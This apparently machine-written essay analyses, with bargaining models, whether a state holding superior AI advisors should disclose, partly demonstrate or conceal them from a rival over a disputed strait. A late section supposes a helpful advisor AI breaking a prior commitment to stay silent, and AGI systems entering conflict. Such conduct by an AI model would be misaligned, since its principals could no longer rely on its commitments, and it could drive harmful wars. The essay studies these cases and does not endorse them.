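# Revealing a decisive AI advisor advantage to deter rivals

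## The choice between showing, hinting at and hiding better AI advice

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a state's leaders forecasts, plans and negotiating advice but leaves decisions to people. A state whose advisors are better than its rival's can expect better results from bargaining, and from war if bargaining fails. That expected gain is its advisor advantage. A state with a large advantage has to decide how much to reveal to its rival. Revealing the advantage might deter the rival from starting a dispute, but it might also help the rival catch up or frighten it into attacking while it still can.

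Two imaginary states, A and B, both claim a strait. Their fleets and missile forces are about equal. B has counted them carefully and is thinking of seizing the main island. B does not know that A's leaders have much better AI advice. If it did, it might leave the island alone.

### What the advisors do

A's leaders use their advisors to predict B's moves, test war plans before committing troops, and look for settlements B would sign. Early versions of this already exist. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, reports that militaries use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, though nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, reports that AI had recently begun to forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

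The same paper explains how better planning could become a military advantage. A planner's depth is the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably judge consequences. Some moves look attractive for several steps and only then go wrong. If A's advisors can plan ten steps ahead and B's only six, A can set a trap that closes at step eight, and B will walk into it. Pruet and colleagues point out that such gains come in jumps. Extra depth helps little until it exceeds the depth of a typical trap, and then a whole class of operations becomes possible, so a modest improvement in A's advisors could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

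In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps imagines an AI system for diplomacy that simulates the economic blowback of sanctions, traces how a blockade would affect a country's domestic politics, and estimates the chance that a conflict escalates through proxies. Leaders with those estimates would know better which threats to make and which offers to accept.

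A better AI advisor gives A an advantage only if A's leaders act on its advice. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well institutions absorb it, and less on the technology.

### Why B cannot see the advantage

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Kreps notes that the progress that matters is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess. B might estimate how many chips A owns and how much electricity they draw. That would give B some idea of the size of A's effort but little idea of how good the advice is.

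Access to the system would help B less than one might expect, because even A would find its foreign-policy advice hard to grade. Suppose A's advisor recommends a concession on fishing rights and the crisis passes. The advice may have been superb, or B may have been bluffing and A conceded for nothing. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, attribute the difficulty to several features of world politics: nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, states deliberately misrepresent their preferences, and leaders pursue several goals at once, so defining success is partly a political act. They also screened 79,954 research papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 on evaluating AI for foreign-policy decisions.

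The problem is worse for war forecasts. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders care most about events for which no real test data exist. Forecasters must rely on models and simulations full of assumptions. AI might improve these, but it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

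This is a problem for A as well as for B. A knows more about its advisors than B does, but it may not know how large its advantage is, in which case it cannot credibly disclose the size.

### Three options for A

A can choose disclosure, which means giving B believable information about the existence and size of its advantage. Making this information believable is the hard part. If A announced that it had superb advisors, B would learn little, because a state with mediocre ones could make the same announcement. Verifiable disclosure, in which B can check the information for itself, avoids this problem if A can find a way to do it.

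A's second option is partial demonstration, which means showing B what the advisors can do but not how they do it. For instance, A might let B watch its system perform a task that both sides can score, while keeping the model, data and training methods secret.

A can instead choose ambiguity, deliberately leaving B unsure whether the advantage exists or how large it is. This can range from dark hints by officials to complete silence. Something close to silence is also what we should expect by default. Pozniak and Sania observe that states have strategic reasons to conceal which tasks, data and models their diplomats and intelligence services use, and that the companies selling the systems have commercial reasons to say little.

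Revealing the advantage is harder to reverse than hiding it, because A cannot make B forget what it has learned. That is a reason for A to wait, unless B is likely to move against the island first. Pruet and colleagues write that it is difficult to say when releasing information about clandestine capabilities is stabilising, and they leave the question open.

### Three ways disclosure can hurt

The most obvious harm from disclosure is copying. Once B knows that AI advice this good is possible and useful, it knows where to direct its money and spies. How much A loses depends on how safe the secret was. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any AI lead short-lived. If those analysts are right, disclosure gives away something A would soon have lost anyway.

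Once B knows of the advantage, it may also find countermeasures, meaning ways to reduce the advantage's effect. These can be much easier than copying. Fearon's example is a general who chooses among several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. No forecaster, however good, can predict the choice before the order goes out. The coin will sometimes pick the second-best route, but B does not need a good AI to use this method. It only needs to know that somebody is predicting its moves. Similarly, a state that knows its rival plans more deeply can become suspicious of attractive openings that might be traps. Part of A's advantage may therefore depend on B not knowing about it.

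The most serious harm is a preventive strike, an attack that B makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries who perceive a severe enough threat could be tempted into preventive conflict, even if the capability they fear turns out to be technically impossible.

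Partial demonstration mainly protects A against copying. It protects less against a preventive strike, and could conceivably make one more likely if B assumes that A is holding back something worse than what it showed.

### War as a failed bargain

Whether these harms outweigh the deterrent effect depends on why states fight. The standard starting point is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there should nearly always be some division of the stake that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asks what stops them from finding it.

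Suppose the strait is worth 100 in total. If A and B fight, each has a 0.5 probability of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10 whatever the result. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than 60, since that leaves B more than 40. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 is therefore better than war for both sides. This set of settlements is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. Fearon uses a version in which war costs each side 20, so his range runs from 30 to 70. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from 100*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to 100*p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

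The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, that there is a true probability of victory even if nobody knows it, and that the two sides can divide the stake. Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that it often does, since states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another.

A's advisors can help it in two places, one of which is inside the range. If A knows exactly what B would accept and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it can ask for almost 60 where it might otherwise have settled for 50. A is then nearly ten points better off, even though the likely course of a war hasn't changed.

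The other is the probability of victory itself, and a change there moves the whole range.

| Case | A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | War is worth, to A | War is worth, to B | A's share in settlements both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Small advantage | 0.55 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 45 to 65 |
| Large advantage | 0.7 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
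| Large advantage, ruinous war | 0.7 | 50 | 20 | −20 | 20 to 100 |

With the small advantage, both sides still prefer an even split of the strait to fighting, but with the large one, A would rather fight than accept 50. Fighting is worth more than 50 to A once its chance of winning passes 0.6.

### What "decisive" means

An advantage is decisive if it is large enough to change who would probably win a war or what settlement each side should accept. In the table, the rise in A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 qualifies when war costs 10. When war costs 50, A is still the likelier winner, but the rise no longer rules out an even split, so the same advisors can matter much less in a more destructive world. Fearon makes a related point about nuclear weapons in his 2025 chapter. The United States has a much larger economy and arsenal than North Korea but still cannot safely invade it. He argues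 that a serious crisis between nuclear powers resembles an auction, won by the side willing to run the higher risk of escalation. Good advice might still help A judge how much risk B will accept, but it would not let A ignore B's weapons.

A's advantage over B can be decisive without being permanent. If it lasts eight months and B's challenge falls within that time, it is decisive for that dispute. How long B expects the lead to last also matters, since a rival that expects to catch up has less reason to do something desperate. Much writing on AI and power considers a far larger and longer-lasting advantage. Patell and Guest use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and they say it is not at all clear that this is possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*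 (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the leading state to hold its lead for good, or even to widen it.

### Why bargaining can still fail

Even in the third row of the table, any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 leaves both sides better off than fighting would. But B, judging by its count of ships and missiles, still believes that the range is 40 to 60.

Fearon finds essentially two mechanisms by which rational states can fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer. The first is private information about a state's strength or willingness to fight, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. States bluff to get better terms, and they hide strengths that a rival could counter. A's advisors are an unusually pure case of private information. The second is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later gain by breaking. A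 and B might agree on every number in the table and still fight, because B expects A to grow stronger and demand more next year, and no court can hold A to this year's deal.

The case for disclosure rests on the first mechanism. If B learns that A's chance of winning is 0.7, it can lower its demands and both sides can avoid the war. But disclosure does nothing to bind A, so a believable demonstration could resolve B's uncertainty about A's strength and still lead to war by alerting B to a commitment problem.

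### A premise, and evidence from neighbouring cases

A's decisive advantage is an assumption here. No public evidence establishes that any state has AI advisors good enough to change who would win a war. Even if one did, solid evidence might be slow to appear because such advice is hard to grade. Little published research addresses the choice between disclosing such advisors, partly demonstrating them and staying ambiguous about them. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related cases, such as secret weapons, intelligence successes and AI systems with other uses, and it applies only in part.

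*Algorithmic Stability* describes the most closely related experiment, a set of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional state in a confrontation with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew the intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The players were thus in B's position, facing a rival whose AI they might or might not understand. But the games concerned AI across the rival's whole military and intelligence apparatus, not just advice to leaders, and CSIS did not test what happens when the rival's AI is known to be decisively better.

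## Theory: how a hidden advantage can lead to war, and why its holder may still hide it

A's leaders know that their advisors have raised A's chance of winning a war over the strait, but B's leaders do not. War would harm both sides, so the natural remedy is for A to tell B about its advantage before a war starts. Fearon's argument about private information explains why telling B may not work, and some arithmetic shows that A may not even want to try.

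### Why the two states do not simply compare notes

Fearon points out that a rational leader should distrust any forecast of a war that leaves out what the other side knows. If A and B pooled everything they knew, they would reach the same forecast and could find a settlement inside the bargaining range. So ignorance can explain a war between rational states only if something also stops them from sharing what they know.

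The incentive to misrepresent stops them. States want a good deal as well as peace, so they bluff about their strength or hide it. They may also hide their willingness to fight, to avoid looking like the aggressor. Rivals know this and discount what they hear. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Berlin took little notice.

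Fearon proves a version of this. In his model, one state can announce anything it likes, and the other then makes a demand without knowing how bad the first would find a war. If the announcement does not itself harm the state that makes it, it changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because any state could copy an announcement that won better terms. Fearon sets aside cases in which the state making the demand picks it at random.

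A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation in public. These actions often work because they raise the risk of war. They are also better suited to showing resolve than to revealing a hidden advantage. If A mobilises, B learns that A is willing to fight but learns little about why A expects to win, so B would probably conclude that A was being stubborn. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness as a sign that they themselves were less likely to win, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's resolve.

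Fearon argues that two sides who pool their information will reach the same forecast, but this assumes that they reason equally well. Part of A's advantage is that its AI advisor helps it reason better. Even if A handed over its intelligence files, B's analysts, working with weaker tools, might still put the odds at 50-50. Fearon counts such disagreements as bounded rationality, outside his strict theory, though he allows that they may cause more wars than secret military facts do. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper on conflict between people and AI systems, lists two likely sources of bargaining failure that apply here: differences in how the two sides analyse information, and the difficulty of measuring what an AI system can do. Both problems seem to carry over to two governments with unequal advisors, probably in a milder form.

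### B's gamble

Suppose the advisors raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75. The strait is still worth 100 and war still costs each side 10, so the expected value of fighting rises from 40 to 65 for A and falls from 40 to 15 for B. B knows that A might have such advisors but cannot tell whether it does.

B makes one final offer, which A can accept or answer with war. A will accept 40 or more if it lacks the advantage, but nothing below 65 if it has it. Only 40 and 65 make sense as offers, because any other offer either gives away more than B needs to or is too low for A to accept in either case.

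| B's offer to A | B's result if A has no advantage | B's result if A has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 (A accepts) | 15 (war) |
| 65 | 35 (A accepts) | 35 (A accepts) |

Let *q* be the probability B assigns to A having the advantage. Offering 40 gives B 60(1 − *q*) + 15*q* on average, or 60 − 45*q*. Offering 65 gives B 35 for certain. The low offer is better for B when 60 − 45*q* is more than 35, or when *q* is below 5/9.

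If B puts the chance at 30 percent, for instance, the low offer is worth 46.5 to it on average, well above 35, so B makes the offer. If A does have the advantage, the gamble fails and the two states go to war, destroying 20 points of value between them, even though neither acted foolishly.

With the same numbers, A cannot avoid war just by saying it has the advantage, because an A without the advantage would have reason to say the same. That A gets 40 if B knows the truth and 65 if B believes it has the advantage, so it would gain 25 points from a lie that B believed.

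A more destructive war makes B more careful. If each side loses 50 by fighting, an A without the advantage will accept an offer of 0 rather than fight, and an A with the advantage will accept 25. B then gambles on the low offer only if *q* is below 1/5. The danger of war shrinks but does not disappear, since a B that is fairly sure A lacks the advantage will still make the low offer.

### Secrets about strength and secrets about cost

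A single final offer is a crude model of diplomacy. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) covers every possible procedure, including longer talks and mediation, in which either side can always walk away and fight. Whether any such procedure can rule out war depends on what the states are hiding. If each is unsure only about the other's costs of war, some procedures prevent war entirely. But if each is unsure about the other's strength and the costs of war are fairly low, every procedure leaves some chance of war.

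Their theorem concerns secrets on both sides, but the strait example illustrates the logic with a secret on only one side. In the first case, everyone knows A's chance of winning is 0.5, and A hides only how much a war would hurt it. Fighting is then worth less than 50 to each side, however much it would hurt A, so both prefer an even split and can settle without A revealing anything.

Now suppose A's secret is its chance of winning. To guarantee peace, a settlement must give A at least 65, the least that an A with the advantage would accept. Without proof, an A that lacks the advantage can claim the same terms, so B must concede 65 in every case and keep 35. B could instead fight whichever A it faces, which is worth 40 − 25*q* to B on average. That is more than 35 whenever *q* is below 1/5. Peace is therefore hardest to guarantee when B considers the advantage unlikely. In that range, no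 negotiating procedure can guarantee peace unless A supplies proof or somebody else makes up B's shortfall. Fey and Ramsay show that a subsidy from a third country can do this. In the strait, if *q* were 0.1, B would need a subsidy of about 2.5 points.

AI advisors could affect both kinds of secret, but a decisive advantage is mainly about strength, which is the less tractable kind.

### When A prefers to hide and fight

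Suppose now that A can prove its advantage to B. Both sides then know that A would win with probability 0.75, and any settlement that gives A between 65 and 85 is better than war for both. If they split the gains from peace evenly, A gets 75 and B gets 25, which leaves each 10 points better off than in a war. If disclosure did not harm A in some other way, A should disclose.

But B will also use what it has learned. Suppose countermeasures such as the general's private coin toss cut A's chance of winning to 0.60. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and an even split of the gains gives A 60. If A had kept quiet, received the offer of 40 and gone to war, it would have expected 65, so it prefers the war.

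A's silence mainly hurts B, which gets 15 in the war instead of the 40 it would have received after disclosure. A has no particular reason to consider that loss when deciding whether to disclose.

In deciding whether to disclose, A compares the war cost it would avoid with the advantage it would lose. When the two sides' war costs are equal, an even split gives A 100 × *p*′, where *p*′ is its chance of winning after disclosure. Silence followed by war gives A 100 × 0.75 − 10 = 65, so A discloses only if *p*′ stays above 0.65. Disclosure must therefore lower A's chance of winning by less than 0.10, which is A's own war cost as a share of the stake (10 out of 100). If the sides' costs differ, the limit is half of their combined cost as a share of the stake.

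A's bargaining power also matters. The table shows A's settlement after disclosure under two assumptions, for comparison with the 65 it expects if it stays silent and goes to war.

| A's chance of winning after disclosure | A's share if the gains are split evenly | A's share if B makes a final offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75 | 65 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.65 | 65 | 55 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 50 |

If B holds all the bargaining power, it offers A exactly what A could get by fighting. A disclosure that leaks nothing useful then leaves A with 65, the same as before, and any useful leak makes A worse off. This is awkward because B's power to make a final offer also tempted it to gamble. Assuming an even split is more favorable to disclosure, but that assumption needs some justification, such as A being able to hold out for better terms once its strength is common knowledge.

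B would promise A a fair share of the gains, or promise not to use what it learns, if A could rely on the promise. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but then the seller has nothing left to sell. B is in the buyer's position. It might help if A disclosed only after B made a commitment, provided the two states could enforce it.

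A must also choose without knowing what B will do with the information. Suppose A expects B either to find countermeasures that cut A's chance of winning to 0.60 or to find nothing. Under an even split, A does better by disclosing than by staying silent as long as it puts the probability of countermeasures below two in three. That probability may be difficult to estimate, and A can make the choice only once.

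The rule favors disclosure much more when war is very destructive. If fighting does 50 in damage to each side, disclosure can lower A's chance of winning by up to 0.50 and still leave A better off. A would therefore gain from disclosure even if it lost the whole 0.25 that the advisors added. If A is purely selfish, it has the most reason to hide its advantage when it expects a war that does little damage, perhaps a quick seizure of an island, and the least reason when it expects a nuclear war.

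Fearon thinks that Japan faced this trade-off before its war with Russia in 1904. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe it for modern secret weapons, where rivals disbelieve a bare claim but respond to proof with countermeasures. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argues that strong states can reduce the risk of war by deliberately making themselves less effective in combat, if stronger states cope better with the handicap. For example, A might leave a squadron in port, which a state without excellent planners would find too dangerous. This could show B that A is strong without revealing the source of its strength. But the handicap also lowers A's chance of winning, so A has to keep it within the same limit.

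### Pretending to be weak

A's demands in the negotiation also give B information about A's strength. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) studied what a strong state would demand if its rival could still prepare for war after hearing the demand.

In his model, one state, which may be strong or weak, makes a single demand, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. If the rival chooses war, it can first pay to mobilise extra forces, which is worth the money only against a strong opponent. A strong state therefore wants the rival to think it is strong while they are bargaining but weak once they are fighting.

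In Slantchev's model, a weak state always makes a modest demand. A strong state chooses at random between a large demand, which reveals its strength, and the modest one, which gives it worse terms but a chance to fight an unprepared rival. The rival rejects large demands more often than modest ones, and mobilises when it rejects a large one. If the strong state would rather fight even a prepared rival than accept the modest settlement, it feigns weakness only when there is a real chance that the rival will refuse. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war.

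Slantchev's example is the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking North Korea. Moving its army across the border openly might have deterred them, but China moved more than 300,000 troops in secret. In late November the American command still believed it faced no more than about 70,000. It launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, and the Chinese army defeated it. Slantchev argues that an open deployment would have exposed the troops to American air power, so China gave up some of its chance of deterring the attack in order to fight better if deterrence failed. Historians disagree about the case, and some think China was determined to fight anyway.

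B's countermeasures against AI advice correspond to the extra forces in the model. They take resources and are worthwhile only against a rival that is predicting B's moves. If the model also applies here, B should not treat a modest demand from A as evidence that A has ordinary advisors.

In Slantchev's model, strong states feign weakness more often when preparation takes more of the rival's resources. If preparation takes few resources, the rival prepares on a mild suspicion and the feint gains little. Some countermeasures to AI forecasting look very easy. A cautious B might randomise its plans against everyone, and A would then be making sacrifices to keep a secret that no longer protected much. Strong states also feign weakness more often when they would do better against a prepared rival, because preparation then helps the rival less, which makes the rival slower to prepare and more willing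 to concede.

### Weapons that stop working once the rival knows

How much A loses by disclosing depends on what kind of capability it has. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that disclosure weakens cyber weapons far more than nuclear ones. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because an enemy that knew all about them still could not stop them. A cyber attack usually depends on a flaw that the target has not noticed, so a warning detailed enough to convince the target also lets it fix the flaw. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment programme, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws within weeks of discovering it. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such weapons are more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent.

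Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about secret attacks on the computer networks that control nuclear forces. Suppose one state has quietly disabled its rival's ability to launch. The rival does not know this and keeps making threats it can no longer carry out. The attacker knows it need not back down, but cannot say why without losing its advantage. Both therefore have good reason to stand firm. Gartzke and Lindsay describe how such a crisis might go, depending on what the rival discovers.

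| | No break-in has happened | A break-in has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Target believes in a break-in it cannot fix | Rival can bluff, or target may strike early | Attacker can coerce, or target may strike early |
| Target believes it has found and fixed a break-in | Hostility spirals | Hostility spirals |

The top right cell is the closest to A and B's situation. The strait case is less extreme, because B's forces still work and B is wrong only about how well they would perform.

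Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions. Some break-ins are hard to undo quickly, for example if the attacker has planted devices in hard-to-reach hardware. The attacker can then reveal the break-in and demand concessions while it lasts, although the victim may back out of the deal once it recovers. A general reputation for skill may also discourage challengers without exposing any particular method.

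AI advice probably falls between the two extremes. A forecast of B's next move resembles a cyber weapon, since B can change the move if it learns of the forecast. General planning skill is more like a missile. Learning that A's advisors can plan ten steps ahead may make B warier, but it does not teach B to do the same. In the example, the advisors add 0.25 to A's chance of winning, and A gains from disclosure only if B can undo less than 0.10 of that, or two-fifths of the improvement. Nobody has measured how much of such an improvement would come from predictions that B could spoil rather than from planning skill. Whether A should disclose may depend more on that division than on the size of the advantage.

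### Would wise advisors disclose anyway?

Advisors good enough to change who wins a war might also be good enough to prevent one by telling A how to reach the peaceful settlement, but it is not safe to assume they would.

An AI advisor's recommendation depends largely on whose interests it serves. An AI system is aligned with A's leaders if it tries to do what they want. If they want the best result for A, an aligned advisor will recommend silence, because the calculation above values silence at 65 and disclosure at 60. The war would destroy 20 points, but this does not change the recommendation, because most of the benefit of avoiding the war would go to B. An advisor that also cared about B's people would recommend disclosure, but the leaders would still have to agree.

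Some current research, such as *Loyal Agents* (2026), trains language-model agents to protect the private information of the people they represent. An opposing model reads each reply and looks for anything that would help it in a negotiation against the agent's user. A diplomatic advisor should be able to keep secrets, but one trained this way would need a strong reason to recommend telling B anything.

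A helpful advisor can also find it hard to stay silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI knows whether the defender it serves is strong or weak and can reveal this to an attacker. If a strong defender's AI stays silent, the attacker assumes the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which cuts the defender's payoff from 3 to 0. The AI therefore discloses whenever the defender is strong, so silence reveals that a defender is weak. The defender might do better if its AI could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case, but a helpful AI that already knows the answer has a reason to break that commitment. If disclosure also cost the defender some of its strength, as it does for A, the AI might stay silent.

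*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series about more capable systems. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least broadly human abilities, that acts for itself instead of advising people. In one part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton sees some reason for optimism. Such systems might let a rival inspect copies of themselves, which would prove their strength and intentions far better than a diplomat could. He also distinguishes a state's strength from the secret technology behind it. If A could reveal that its chance of winning is 0.75 without revealing why, B would have less to counter and A would have much more reason to disclose. Clifton warns that limiting disclosure this way may be difficult.

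Clifton gives several reasons why even very capable systems might fight. Building a more transparent system takes time, and a state that stops to do it may fall behind. The ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive well before the ability to inspect a rival's mind. Some facts about willingness to fight may be so complicated that a rival could learn them only by running enormous simulations. The first two reasons apply fairly directly to A and B, whose advisors are early systems that neither side can read. Clifton adds that small improvements in disclosure and commitment could make matters worse, even if perfect versions would solve the problem. For instance, states might make more threats if they could commit to them more credibly.

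Suppose, though, that A's advisors find a perfect method of proof that reveals nothing else. A and B now agree on every number, and any settlement between 65 and 85 is better than war for both, but they still have to choose one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that intelligence and good values do not determine which one they choose. Kennedy and Khrushchev both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and came close to one in 1962, and according to the article, making both men superintelligent would probably not have guaranteed a peaceful outcome.

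Several standards of fairness are reasonable, so the two sides may choose different ones. A's advisors might recommend an even division of the gains from peace, which gives A 75. B's might recommend the settlement closest to an even division of the strait, which gives A 65. Each side may have committed itself to refusing unfair offers, which is a sound policy for a state that does not want others to exploit it. If both keep their commitments, they go to war over a difference of ten points, even though neither has any secrets left.

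Advisors that different developers build separately may be especially prone to this, because each has learned its standards from different data and opponents. They may also start from different assumptions about how often threats are bluffs, and those assumptions may never converge, even with more evidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares them to people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Among university students in Western countries, average offers are typically 42 to 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, they ranged from 25 to 57 percent. This is only suggestive evidence about AI systems, but it shows that capable negotiators can learn different ideas of a decent offer.

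Handing the disagreement to still better advisors may not help, since choosing between the standards is another bargain with a winner and a loser. The article suggests that developers agree on compatible standards early, while they are still unsure whom each standard would favour. Likewise, A and B could agree more easily on a rule for dividing the gains before either knew whose advisors were better. By the time A has an advantage to disclose, it also knows that it prefers 75 to 65.

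## Theory: how a rival may answer disclosure by catching up or striking first

In the examples so far, A and B settle the dispute over the strait once, and A either has an advantage or doesn't. In practice the two states will bargain repeatedly, and the balance between them may change in the meantime. If A's advisors are still improving when B learns about them, B can respond in two ways that those examples left out, by speeding up its own AI programme or by attacking before A's advisors are ready.

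### War now or worse terms later

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the standard analysis of the decision to attack early. He assumes that both sides know everything about each other, so any war in his models comes from a commitment problem. A state that is weak now but will be strong later can buy off its rival only with what it has today and what it can credibly promise for later. The rival attacks if it can get more than that by fighting now.

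Suppose that today's stake in the strait is worth 100 and the future stake is worth 300. A and B are equally strong today. A war now would settle both stakes permanently, so the winner would take all 400, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 to B. If B waits, A's advisors will raise A's chance of winning a later war to 0.75.

A can offer B all of today's stake, worth 100, to keep the peace, but it cannot commit now to what it will offer later. B could expect 0.25 × 300 − 10 = 65 from fighting later, so if A dictates terms then, B will get only 65. Peace is therefore worth at most 165 to B, less than the 190 it could expect from attacking now, so B attacks. If B held the bargaining power later instead, A would still refuse anything below the 215 it could expect from fighting, which would leave B with 85. Peace would then be worth at most 185 to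 B, which is still less than 190.

Now suppose B sees only a 50% chance that the shift is coming. If it doesn't come, B could expect 140 from a later war, so the future is worth at least 102.5 to B on average. Peace is then worth up to 202.5 to B even if A dictates the later terms, so B waits.

| Who sets the later terms | Most that peace is worth to B if it is sure of the shift | Most that peace is worth to B if it is half sure | War now, to B |
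|---|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 202.5 | 190 |
| Neither (they split the gains evenly) | 175 | 212.5 | 190 |
| B | 185 | 222.5 | 190 |

In this example, a disclosure that removes B's doubt causes the war and leaves A worse off. If A will dictate the later terms and B is only half sure that A's advisors will succeed, A has to give up 87.5 of today's stake to keep the peace. A then ends up with 247.5 in total if the advisors succeed. If A instead proves in advance that they will succeed, B attacks and A can expect only 190.

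Even if A stays quiet, B could treat an offer of 87.5 as evidence that A's advisors will succeed, because an A that knew they would fail would rather fight than concede that much. The example therefore works best if A, like B, does not yet know whether they will succeed. If A knows they will, it can conceal this by making a concession only while B puts the chance of a shift below about 27 percent. A smaller concession is then enough, and an A that knew its advisors would fail would make it too.

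Under Powell's general test, such a war is unavoidable if the amount the rising state can secure by force grows by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting. A can secure 190 now and 215 later, an increase of 25, which is more than the combined 20 that the two sides would lose in a war.

The theory of private information suggests that states should become less likely to fight as they learn more about each other. Powell thinks that in the 1930s better information instead brought war closer. Britain and France made ever larger concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell accepts that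 his reading depends on a judgement about what would have happened if both sides had known everything.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the future consists of three more years, each worth 100. If A's chance of winning jumps to 0.75 next year, the calculation above applies. If it rises in three equal yearly steps instead, B could still expect 115 from a war next year, so peace is worth up to 215 to B today and it has no reason to attack. A can again offer B enough to keep the peace in each later year. If AI advisors' gains in planning depth arrive in jumps, as Pruet and colleagues suggest, they could give B more reason to attack than gradual gains would.

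### When the advantage is already in place

Disclosure deters B in the case where A already has the advantage and an attack cannot remove it. B's chance of winning is then 0.25 both today and tomorrow, so neither is a better time for B to attack. Fighting now is worth 0.25 × 400 − 10 = 90 to B, down from the 190 it expected before the disclosure. B can still expect 65 from the future if it waits, so A needs to offer it only 25 of today's stake.

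A therefore has a reason to wait until its advisors work before it reveals them. But suppose B could remove the advisors by destroying A's data centres in a surprise attack, which would make the war even again. In a single round with a stake of 100, A could get 65 by attacking first, and B could get 40 by attacking first. Each would need at least that much to hold back, which adds up to 105, but there is only 100 to divide. Powell treats this as another version of the same problem, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

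Backup copies of the advisor would help A keep its advantage after a surprise attack. If A's chance of winning after such an attack stayed above 0.55, some division of the strait would again satisfy both sides. Because an advisor is software, A may be able to store copies in several places, but it would also need surviving chips to run them and staff who know how to use them. A would be better off arranging all of this before it discloses anything.

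A demonstration of this year's advisors may also convince B that next year's will be much better. B would then be in the same position as in the first example, even though A has shown it only a finished system.

A itself may attack. Suppose A has its 0.75 chance now, but B will catch up and make the odds even again. Fighting now is worth 290 to A. For peace, B can offer at most all of today's stake plus between 140 and 160 later, which totals no more than 260. A has a stronger reason to attack here than B had in the first example, because peace is worth at least 30 points less than war, compared with 5 points less there. If disclosure helps B catch up quickly, it can give A a motive to attack before its lead disappears.

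Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They develop variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence. They think the probability of war is low, but higher when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on the technology than when its rival is trying to prevent one.

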